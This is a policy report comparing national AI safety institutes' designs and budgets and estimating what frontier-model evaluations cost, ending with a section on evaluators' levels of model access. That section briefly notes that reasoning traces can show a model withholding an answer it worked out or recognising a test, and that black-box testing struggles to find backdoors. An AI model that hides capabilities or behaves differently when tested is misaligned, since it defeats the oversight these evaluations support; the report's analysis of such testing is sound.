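The EU AI Office must check whether developers are following a law, so it needs tests that can support enforcement. It is buying many of these tests through the €9.08 million tender, part of which went to FAR.AI's consortium. According to the Future of Life Institute, five of the tender's six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks to society.

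*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists €1.8 million for work on risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, €2 million for cyberattack risks and €1.8 million for loss-of-control risks. That leaves about €3.5 million for the tender's other three lots. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. It pays for contractors, so the salaries of the AI Office's own officials are a separate expense.

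If every contract lasts three years, as FAR.AI's does, the tender is worth about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of the UK institute's budget. The CBRN lot is worth €600,000 a year, enough to pay about five specialists at the C$200,000 per person used earlier for Canada. FAR.AI shares this money with several partners, including SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights, so each organisation can probably assign only one or two people.

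The contractors employ the testers but choose the tests together with the regulator. Under the EU AI Office's tender notice, the contractors and the regulator first hold workshops to work out how a model could cause a particular kind of harm and to set thresholds. The contractors then build tests to match. For biological weapons, a workshop might describe a person with little training who is trying to grow a dangerous virus. The threshold might be the point at which a model's advice makes success much more likely, and the test would measure how close a model comes to that point.

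The new evaluation tools will be private to the European Commission, so outside researchers can't check how good the tests are. This is a bigger problem for a regulator than for an advisory institute, because a company could face legal consequences for a result it can't examine.

SecureBio's biological threat tests are the clearest example of an EU-funded evaluation. The winners of the other five lots are less clear.

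Contracts also take months to arrange. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, and SecureBio announced its selection on 3 February 2026, more than five months later. A new model can come out and go out of date in that time. The delay matters less once a contract is running, but it will recur whenever the office needs to test for a risk its existing contracts don't cover.

The office also needs qualified evaluators to bid. The LessWrong post called the tender "perfect for our experts" and complained that AI safety organisations were missing such opportunities. Many of these organisations are small and have never dealt with European procurement rules, so a regulator that relies on tenders may end up hiring the contractors who are best at writing bids.

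### Institutes inside a university or an agency

Singapore made an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The centre has a S$50 million grant from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. According to The Edge Singapore, the grant began in October 2022 and was to last five years. That averages S$10 million a year.

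The grant covers all of the centre's research on digital trust, and it began more than a year before Britain announced the first AI safety institute. Commentators sometimes treat it as the budget of Singapore's safety institute alone. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, puts the institute's budget at about A$11 million a year. This is roughly S$10 million, so the figure seems to be the whole centre's grant. The share that goes to AI safety is unclear. The grant should run out in autumn 2027, so Singapore will soon have to decide how much to spend on the institute itself.

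The university hosts the researchers but doesn't set the agenda alone. Singapore AISI describes the institute as a partnership with IMDA, which both regulates Singapore's technology sector and helps it grow. In November 2024, IMDA and the US non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge, in which people tried to get language models to give culturally biased answers. Such testing is a sensible use of a small budget, because American developers are less likely to test their models thoroughly in Asian languages.

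South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* described a plan for three divisions, covering policy, evaluation and technology. About ten ETRI employees would start the work, and around 20 new staff would join later.

The institute started with eight staff, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. It expected to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. The same report linked the staff shortage to the decision to make the institute part of ETRI. If the three divisions end up equal in size, South Korea will have about ten people working on evaluation. There is no clear public figure for their cost.

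South Korea's institute has a basis in law, which Britain's lacks. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD, the act provides for an AI safety institute alongside support for the AI industry. Kim, the first director, stressed that the institute was not a regulator and did not want safety rules to become obstacles for Korean companies. Exporters' needs are therefore likely to influence what the institute tests.

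Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in Japan's institute (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Involving so many bodies should help test results reach the officials who need them, but it probably also makes it harder to agree on what to test, since a health ministry and a cybersecurity agency worry about different failures.

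The Japan AI Safety Institute assesses the safety of AI systems and publishes guidance, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists work on evaluation methods and guides first among its main activities. A guide can help hundreds of companies test their own products, which a team of 30 could never do for them, but the government can't learn from it what the newest frontier model can do.

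In a draft national AI plan of December 2025, the Japanese government called for the institute to double its staff "immediately" from about 30, according to The Legal Wire. The prime minister has proposed expanding it to around 200 people, about the size of Britain's institute, JD Supra reported. A staff of 200 would have far more room to do its own testing than a staff of 60. Neither target seems to have come with a published budget.

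The three countries started their institutes quickly because the hosts already had offices, payrolls and researchers. But this arrangement means outsiders can hardly tell how much money goes to evaluation. An institute may also have to compete with its host's older projects for good staff.

### Sharing the work among existing bodies

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), inaugurated on 31 January 2025, connects four organisations that keep their own staff: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that provides technical expertise on digital platforms. INESIA does not appear to have a published budget. Much of its cost is probably spread across the accounts of its four members, which also do a lot of other work.

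The best feature of this design is that one member already tested AI professionally. LNE (2025) reported that it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations over more than 15 years, or about 100 a year, on systems that process language, recognise images or control robots. It reported this figure ten days after INESIA's inauguration, so the figure reflects earlier French experience and almost none of the new institute's own work. A laboratory that is good at testing robots must also still learn how to test whether a language model can break into a computer network.

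Four organisations share INESIA's work, which makes it harder to settle who chooses the tests. ANSSI will want to know about cyberattacks, while PEReN's experience is with online platforms. In the French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), ministers presented INESIA as a way to create public trust in AI, much as Canada did with its own institute. That aim is too broad to determine which test should come first.

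IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes the IndiaAI Safety Institute as a hub that universities, research institutes and companies join to carry out projects. The projects come under the "Safe and Trusted" part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that mostly supports computing, start-ups and AI development. The government decides which projects to fund, and the partners employ the people who do the work. A ministerial answer to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), lists AI governance testing and tools for auditing algorithms among the subjects the government had chosen.

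Very little of the mission's budget is for safety. In March 2024, the cabinet approved ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, the government's Press Information Bureau reported. A crore is ten million, so this is more than US$1 billion. In December 2024, the government gave parliament a breakdown that put the Safe and Trusted part at ₹20.46 crore over the five years, a little more than US$2 million, or 0.2% of the total.

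India's AI mission has spent far less than its headline figure. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows how far the annual amounts have fallen short.

| Fiscal year | IndiaAI Mission, ₹ crore | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 19.24 | Actually spent |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | Original budget |
| 2025–26 | 800 | Revised estimate |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Budget |

Even if the mission spends all of its revised estimate and its latest budget, it will have used about 18% of the five-year total after three years. Most of the delay is probably in computing, the mission's largest item, and doesn't show that the safety projects are also late. Dividing the ₹10,371.92 crore total by five greatly overstates India's annual AI spending, and overstates its annual safety spending by a factor of several hundred.

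China also relies on a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Chinese institutions presented it in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an academy under the industry ministry. They have their own staff and choose much of their own research. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai laboratory published tests of recent models for risks such as cyberattacks and deception. The association does not appear to publish a budget, and its members' total funding would be a poor measure of spending on evaluation because some of them also build AI models.

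### New institutes in Australia and Germany

Australia has the simplest arrangement and the clearest budget. Its AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department, which employs the institute's staff and chooses its work. The institute's stated goals are to analyse and test new AI models and applications, support regulators and other agencies, and influence how AI develops in Australia and abroad.

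The Australian government promised A$29.9 million when it announced the institute in November 2025. A departmental document published by the Parliament of Australia gives A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 with no end date. Such open-ended funding is unusual. Canada's first C$50 million runs out in 2029 and Britain's current plans stop in 2030, but the Australian institute's researchers can expect their jobs to continue after that unless a government cuts the funding.

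However, the amount is small. At the Canadian cost per employee, A$7.9 million would pay for fewer than 40 people, with nothing left for computing. The institute also started with less funding, A$3.5 million in the financial year when AAP's *AI on a budget* was published. If that year was 2025–26, funding for the other three years averages A$8.8 million.

Senator David Pocock asked at a parliamentary hearing why Australia was spending so little compared with Britain and Canada. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, strongly defended the institute. Britain does spend far more, as ADM+S converts the UK institute's four-year funding to about A$460 million, or A$115 million a year, which is 15 times Australia's average. Canada's spending is much closer to Australia's, since its first C$50 million works out at about A$11 million a year.

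According to ADM+S, the institute will use this money to study the harms AI is doing to Australians now, especially to marginalised people, as well as the risks from frontier models. Britain gave its own institute far more money but dropped bias from its remit. Australia's broader remit may be fairer to the people AI is already harming, but a team of this size can't cover both areas in depth. The Australian institute hasn't yet become known for an evaluation of its own.

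The government also announced the institute before it had finished the design. Papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law show that officials asked ministers to note their approach by 8 December 2025, about two weeks after the announcement, which is a short gap compared with Germany's.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, which opened in Berlin on 31 August. So far it is a "virtual" body that draws on two agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. The BSI covers security and the network agency covers safety, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). So for now, Germany's institute works much more like France's than Australia's.

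The German government hasn't said what its AI Safety Institute (AISI) will cost. The launch announcement gave no budget or number of posts, according to FAME Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). On 27 October, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term staffing and funding.

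Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a paper from Germany's digital industry association, asks for at least €100 million for the institute's first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. Another proposal would give the institute €60 million a year. Bitkom used the UK institute as its model and said the money was needed for competitive salaries and secure infrastructure. It also wanted the government to release the money in stages, which would make it harder for spending to get ahead of hiring.

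The federal budget doesn't show how much Germany now spends on evaluation. Menhard (2026), in *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* ("the federal government obscures its AI spending"), reported that the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation tried to add up the AI money in the main 2026 budget. Budget lines clearly linked to AI came to just over €800 million. About €400 million remained after the researchers examined the individual items in those lines. Of that, €274 million was for AI mixed with other things, and only about €125 million was clearly for AI.

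Bitkom's €75 million would equal 60% of that last figure. The institute's supporters are therefore asking for one of the largest identifiable AI items in the budget, while the digital ministry's biggest AI line is due to fall by about 9% in 2027. The ministry also has €80 million in 2027 for using AI in public administration and business, but that money isn't for evaluation, and neither is Germany's €100 million for LawZero.

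Money alone would not solve the staffing problem, because German rules normally forbid organisations that depend on federal funding from paying their employees more than comparable civil servants. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. SPRIND can decide for itself to pay more when there are compelling reasons, and it can carry 30% of its annual federal money over into later years.

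They acknowledge that a company does not get these freedoms automatically. SPRIND has them under its own law, and Germany would have to pass a similar one, whereas Britain raised its testers' pay with an allowance. Another weakness of the present arrangement is that the institute depends on the network agency, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act. Developers may therefore be reluctant to share confidential information with the institute, even though the government says it will not regulate anyone.

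Wählisch (2026) argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the contest between German cities to host the institute matters much less than its mandate, its relationship with other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. This seems right. Germany has made no promises to Saarbrücken or Munich, but the two cities may still compete for the institute's second phase, and a regional compromise would be a poor reason to separate testers from the ministries they advise.

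### Canada's place among them

Canada's institute combines several of these designs. Like Australia's, it has an office inside the industry department. Its research council takes on projects that the government chooses, as ETRI does in South Korea. But the largest known share of its money goes through CIFAR to university researchers, and in this respect it most resembles India's. The table converts the published amounts at approximate exchange rates.

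| Government | Who employs the testers or researchers | Published amount per year | In C$ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Contractors | €3 million, for contractors only | 5 |
| Singapore | A university centre | S$10 million, for the whole centre | 10 |
| South Korea | A state laboratory | No clear figure | |
| Japan | A government agency | No clear figure | |
| France | Four public bodies | No clear figure | |
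| India | Universities, institutes and companies | ₹4 crore, for safety projects | 0.6 |
| China | Universities and laboratories | No clear figure | |
| Australia | The industry department | A$7.5 million | 7 |
| Germany | Two federal agencies | No clear figure | |
| Canada | Universities and the research council | C$10 million, first commitment only | 10 |

Canada therefore ranks near the top of this group, even without counting its second C$50 million. But few of CIFAR's projects evaluate models, so Canada gets less testing for its money than the ranking suggests. The EU has much less money, but its contractors have to deliver the tests the AI Office orders.

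If Canada spends the second C$50 million over five years from 2026–27, the institute will have C$20 million a year until 2029. That is about what the US centre had in 2026, when it funded a standing team that tests new models. Canada could afford a similar team, unless ISED sends most of the new money through CIFAR again.

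## What does evaluating an advanced model cost, and how far do national budgets go?

With C$10 million a year, a government could probably test about eight advanced models in depth. Most of the money would pay for people, because running a test is often surprisingly cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK institute put the price of one attempt at its simulated corporate network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is less than an hour of expert labour, which METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI agents, valued at $150. (Amounts marked $ are in US dollars.)

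### The price of one attempt

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the clearest public figures for the cost of testing AI agents. The researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

Costs vary widely around that average. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), testing one agent on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running the most expensive of three frontier models once through a software engineering benchmark cost more than $2,200. A more expensive test doesn't guarantee a better result. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

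Longer tasks cost more per attempt. The UK institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at its short hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens each, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The last row of the table is estimated from the network test's price per token.

| Task | Size of one attempt | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Average of 21,730 attempts | $1.84 |
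| UK institute's short hacking tasks | Up to 50 million tokens | About $10 |
| UK institute's corporate network | Up to 100 million tokens | About $85 |
| PaperBench, reproducing a machine-learning paper | 12 hours on one graphics processor | About $466, including grading |
| A task that would take a person a week | A billion tokens | About $850 |

At each step, an agent's model reprocesses the task, its earlier actions and their results before generating its next action, so a task with 500 steps can use far more than ten times the tokens of one with 50. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives rough figures for agents' token use: thousands for a job that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's job, and billions for a week's work.

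Advertised prices are a poor guide to the final bill. One widely repeated estimate put a single attempt at the network with Anthropic's Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this estimate charged all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the price of text the model writes, while text it reads costs $25 per million. The true figure was probably much lower still, because developers usually charge less for text that a model has already processed. Bowley (2026) notes in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which would make an attempt about $425.

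Testers can limit costs by capping the number of tokens, but a low cap makes a model look weaker than it is. When the UK institute raised its cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the newest models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14. No model completed the corporate network test with fewer than 30 million tokens. The institute found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before.

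A higher token limit isn't always worth paying for. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how the limit affects scores on several public benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved scores by about 12 percentage points. On a software engineering benchmark, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On a medical benchmark, every model had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. A testing unit can therefore save a lot of money by finding out where extra tokens help before it pays for the full set of runs.

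Tests of whether AI can do AI research are more expensive because the agent needs computers for its own experiments. METR spent more than $10,000 on six runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thought its setup was probably inefficient, since it gave the agents constant access to four large computing nodes.

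### How many runs are enough?

A model that completes a task once may fail the next time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, in ten attempts each at the corporate network, Mythos Preview finished six times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that Mythos Preview is twice as good.

If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent attempts, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately:

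p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Mythos Preview, *p* is 0.6 and *n* is 10, which gives 60% plus or minus 30 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the result is 30% plus or minus 28 points. The two ranges overlap heavily, and the margin on the difference between the models is about 42 points, larger than the 30-point difference itself. (The formula is rough for samples this small, but better formulas lead to the same conclusion.)

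The testers would need 93 attempts to reduce Mythos Preview's margin to 10 points. At $85 each, these would cost about $7,900, or nearly $40,000 at five times the price. Halving the margin again would take four times as many attempts.

Repeating the same tasks also improves precision less than it seems to. The UK institute compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, or 350 attempts per model. If a model had the same 50% chance on every task, the margin of error would be about 5 points. If it always solved half the tasks and never solved the other half, the repeats would add no information about how it would do on new tasks, and the margin would be about 12 points. Real results fall between the two. A unit that wants precise results therefore has to pay for more tasks as well as more attempts.

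In METR's experiment, two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress during their runs, but the improvement disappeared when METR tested their final programs again. The agents had been selecting measurements that were favourable by chance, which can happen when measurements aren't repeated.

Reliability also matters for its own sake. Hugging Face cites a customer service benchmark on which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. The 25% figure may be more useful to a company that wants to use the agent. But a model that succeeds at a cyberattack once in eight attempts is already a problem, because an attacker can keep trying.

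Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000 (C$430,000). Hugging Face argues that academics, journalists and AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. This is convincing for a university group but less so for a national institute, since all eight rounds would cost roughly as much as two technical employees.

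Some methods reduce evaluation costs, but they work best on simple tests. According to Hugging Face, researchers can cut a set of written questions by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a two- to 3.5-fold saving from keeping only tasks of medium difficulty. *EarlyEval* saves money by predicting whether an attempt will succeed and stopping it early.

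Both methods are designed to preserve scores or rankings, but safety testers often care most about rare successes on the hardest tasks. About 8% of the UK institute's hacking tasks were solved only after an agent had used more than ten million tokens. A unit that dropped very hard tasks, or stopped attempts that looked hopeless, could miss such successes.

### Why tests wear out

Evaluators also have to keep buying new tests. Mythos Preview solved all six of the UK institute's longest short-form tasks on every attempt, even with the low cap of 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Once a model solves every task in a test, evaluators know the minimum it can do, but they can't tell how far it exceeds that level or whether the next version has improved.

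The institute said it was developing harder networks and adding active defenders. This work is slow and expensive because an expert has to design the problem, build the software, check that a solution exists and rule out easy shortcuts. A task that takes 40 hours to write and check would cost $6,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour, as much as 600 average attempts at a short task.

Human baselines add to the cost. Testers time experts on a task so that they can say, for example, that a model completed work that would take a skilled person ten hours. Timing three experts would cost $4,500 for a ten-hour task and $18,000 for a week-long one. The UK institute has timed people on just over a third of its short hacking tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human results for the six longest tasks, which are the most informative about new models and the most expensive to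 time.

Cost alone is a poor reason to give up on human baselines. An expert's guess at how long a task takes people can be badly wrong, and a government told that a model can do "a day's work" may act on that figure. But a small unit can't time several people on every task, so it makes sense to concentrate on the tasks that newer models have only just begun to solve.

### Novices, laboratories and secure systems

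Some risks depend on what a model helps people do. A model may answer questions about viruses correctly without helping a beginner much in a laboratory. To measure that help, researchers can give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task with steps similar to those of a dangerous one.

The cost of a trial depends mostly on the number of participants. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with a search engine, and researchers want to know whether a model raises that to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 82 people in each group. If the model raises success only to 30%, they need more than 290 in each. A trial with 20 people could detect a very large effect, but a negative result would be very weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

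If 164 people each spend 40 hours in the trial and earn C$35 an hour, their pay comes to about C$230,000. The researchers also need supervisors, supplies and laboratory space. Such a trial takes weeks or months, so the model may be out of date by the end, and governments can't repeat the trial for every release. It is more useful as an occasional check on whether cheaper written tests measure something that matters in practice.

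Building a dedicated laboratory would cost far more than a small unit could afford. As an indication of scale, HM Treasury has set aside £100 million (about C$180 million) for Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, although that is not an evaluation laboratory. A unit with C$10 million a year would have to rent space or pay an existing laboratory.

Secure systems also need testing, and the UK institute used AI to look for weaknesses in its own. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data, using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. But the institute reported that its most experienced engineers had to separate the important warnings from the noise. Source code analysis took the most human time, though it was easy to set up.

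### A worked budget for C$10 million

The estimate below is for a unit that spends its whole budget on evaluation. It uses C$200,000 per employee, the figure used earlier for Canada, and C$200 an hour for outside experts, which is close to METR's rate of $150. The amounts for the laboratory and secure systems are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | C$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 people | 6.00 |
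| Running models | 8 in-depth evaluations and 20 quick checks | 0.83 |
| New tasks | 60 tasks, with 40 expert hours each | 0.48 |
| Human baselines | 3 experts for 10 hours on each new task | 0.36 |
| Pay for novices | 164 people for 40 hours at C$35 an hour | 0.23 |
| Laboratory | C$3,000 per novice for space, supplies and supervision | 0.49 |
| Secure systems | Rented computing, isolation, monitoring and outside security tests | 1.00 |
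| Reserve | Unexpected tests, travel and repairs | 0.61 |
| Total | | 10.00 |

An in-depth evaluation here means ten attempts at each of 200 short tasks, ten attempts at each of three simulated networks, and five attempts at each of ten tasks that would take a person a week. At the prices given earlier, the short tasks cost $20,000, the networks $2,550 and the long tasks $42,500, for a total of about $65,000 (C$87,000) per model. A quick check, with five attempts at each of 100 short tasks, costs $5,000.

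Staff time determines the number of evaluations. Suppose 24 of the 30 employees are technical, work 44 weeks a year, and spend half of that time testing models and the other half building tests, running the trial and maintaining the software. This gives 528 person-weeks of testing a year. If an in-depth evaluation takes 60 person-weeks and a quick check takes two, eight in-depth evaluations and 20 quick checks would take 520.

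The 60 person-week estimate is the least certain assumption. It has to cover setting up the tests, fixing failures, reading what the agents did, checking surprising results and writing the report. A team that already has good software and tests could work much faster, at least for capability tests. Behaviour tests may take longer, because someone has to judge whether the model did something wrong.

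On these assumptions, the unit could finish an in-depth evaluation every six or seven weeks, but developers don't release models at regular intervals. To complete 60 person-weeks of work in the three weeks before a release, the unit would need 20 of its 24 technical staff. If two companies released models in the same month, it would have to choose between them or test both less thoroughly. The UK institute, which has a much larger budget, had evaluated more than 30 models by March 2026, or about a dozen a year.

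If the newest models cost five times as much to use, as Mythos Preview does compared with Opus 4.6, the same testing schedule would cost C$4.2 million instead of C$0.83 million. The unit would have to cut staff to pay for it, and could manage only four in-depth evaluations a year while keeping its reserve. If it dropped the week-long tasks, it could manage six, but it would learn less about what the models can do when they work alone for a long time.

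Prices could also fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold each year. Evaluators benefit less than ordinary users because they test the newest models, and much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on models that cost more to run.

If an in-depth evaluation takes 120 person-weeks instead of 60, the number of evaluations falls from eight to four, about the same effect as a fivefold increase in model prices. Free access to models would help, but a unit that can't hire enough people, or whose staff spend their time repairing unreliable software, will still test very few models.

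Canada's first C$50 million also averages C$10 million a year, but C$5.4 million of that goes to CIFAR. The remaining C$4.6 million a year would cover less than half the cost of a unit like this.

### National budgets in one currency

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to US$161 million in October 2026, or about US$1.34 to the pound. At C$1.80 to the pound, that makes the US dollar worth about C$1.34. The other rates in the table are approximate.

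| Programme | Year | Amount per year | Exchange rate | C$ million | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 2026–27 | £60 million | £1 = C$1.80 | 108 | Commitment |
| UK institute, with the extra £120 million | 2027–28, if spread over three years | £100 million | £1 = C$1.80 | 180 | Commitment |
| US centre | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | US$1 = C$1.34 | 13 | Appropriation |
| US centre, with half its loan | Fiscal 2026 | $15 million | US$1 = C$1.34 | 20 | Appropriation and loan |
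| US centre | Fiscal 2027 | $27 million | US$1 = C$1.34 | 36 | Request, not yet voted |
| Canadian institute, first C$50 million | Average, 2024–25 to 2028–29 | C$10 million | None needed | 10 | Commitment |
| Canadian institute, both sums | 2026–27, if the second lasts five years | C$20 million | None needed | 20 | Commitment |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Average, 2022 to 2027 | S$10 million | S$1 = C$1.04 | 10 | Commitment |
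| Australian institute | Average, 2025–26 to 2028–29 | A$7.5 million | A$1 = C$0.92 | 7 | Commitment |
| EU AI Office's contractors | Average over three years | €3 million | €1 = C$1.60 | 5 | Commitment |
| India's safety projects | Average over five years | ₹4 crore | ₹1 crore = C$0.15 million | 0.6 | Commitment |

None of these figures measures actual spending. Some governments may have spent much less than the amounts in the table, as India has on its wider AI programme. The table omits South Korea, Japan, France, Germany and China because they have no clear published budget.

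The UK institute's C$108 million equals almost 11 of the worked units, though only part of it pays for testing. The table shows that Britain spends several times as much as any other government listed, but the other figures also cover different things, so we can't tell from them whether Singapore spends more on evaluation than Australia.

The number of staff a budget will buy also depends on local salaries. At NIST's cost of US$203,000 per employee, US$15 million pays for about 74 people. Converted to Canadian dollars, the same sum would pay for about 100 at C$200,000 each. Countries with lower salaries can therefore get more testing for their money, as long as their best researchers don't leave for American companies. Model usage is no cheaper for them, because developers generally charge the same prices everywhere.

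### Evaluation next to the rest of the AI economy

Britain also gives evaluation a larger share of its AI spending. Highways Magazine reported that the 2025 Spending Review allocated £2 billion to AI for the four years to 2029–30. The UK institute's £240 million is 12% of that. The Canadian institute receives about 2% of the funding in Canada's June strategy, and safety receives 0.2% of the funding in India's AI programme.

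These percentages depend on what a government chooses to count. Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader* describes a £2.5 billion British package that includes quantum technology. The institute's £240 million would be less than 10% of that package. A government could also raise its evaluation share by cancelling a supercomputer, without giving its testers any more money.

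It may be more useful to compare evaluation budgets with those of programmes that have similar aims. Britain's October package gives £60 million to a National Cyber Shield and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, a combined total slightly above the additional £120 million for the UK institute. This balance seems reasonable, since a warning about a model's hacking ability is only useful if somebody can fix the vulnerable systems.

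The gap between these budgets and developers' spending is wider. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million, which is probably too low for the largest recent models. Even at that estimate, the C$10 million unit would cost only 7–15% as much per year as training one such model. The UK institute's £60 million a year, about $80 million, would pay to train roughly one.

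OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. That is more than three times the £60 million a year planned for the UK institute, though the credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, because they only have to supply the computing.

These comparisons show that developers could easily pay for far more testing and can outbid governments for staff. Public evaluators don't necessarily need budgets anywhere near as large, because testing a model costs much less than training it. The cost of testing may hardly change if a developer spends twice as much on training its next model, but evaluators will need more people and a bigger computing budget if it releases twice as many models or if the models work alone for weeks instead of hours.

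## How do public evaluators get access to models, and what do they publish?

Public evaluators usually see a model before its release because the developer agrees to show it to them. The European Union can also legally demand access, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. Evaluators have a lot of freedom over what they publish. The US centre has stopped releasing its research, and Canada has promised "transparent evaluations" without defining the term.

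### What each level of access shows

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but has only the public interface that customers use. If the model refuses to answer, the tester learns that the safeguards held against those questions, but very little about what the model knows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on customers' requests can leave a tester with too few attempts for a reliable result.

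The developer can remove the safeguards for the tester by switching off the filters that screen questions and answers, or by supplying a "helpful-only" version never trained to refuse. If this version answers a virology question incorrectly, the most likely cause is a gap in its knowledge. The US centre often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

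Some developers also let testers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can reveal that the model worked out the answer but withheld it, or that it recognised a possible test. It is useful evidence but not proof, because the written steps may not match how the model reached its answer.

In all these cases the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out, which researchers call black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have only this level of access. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible questions this way, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors.

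Deeper access lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a set of examples, such as a few hundred answered virology questions, to see whether hidden knowledge comes out. This gives a better estimate of the most that a determined user could get from the model. Developers may also show testers the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. If a model produces one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate the risk of that exact answer, though not of every other way to phrase it.

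The fullest technical access is to the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. With them, testers can examine and alter the model's internal signals while it runs, which sometimes reveals behaviour that no question had triggered. A tester with a copy can also repeat a test on the same model a year later. Testers can do most of this work without receiving a copy of the weights, by using a controlled interface or visiting the developer's offices.

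Internal documents help with questions that testing alone can't settle. If a developer says it removed dangerous virology papers from its training data, evaluators could use its records to check how much got past the filter. They could also compare their findings with the developer's own test results to see whether they had missed something. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but a tester can't check it without seeing those results.

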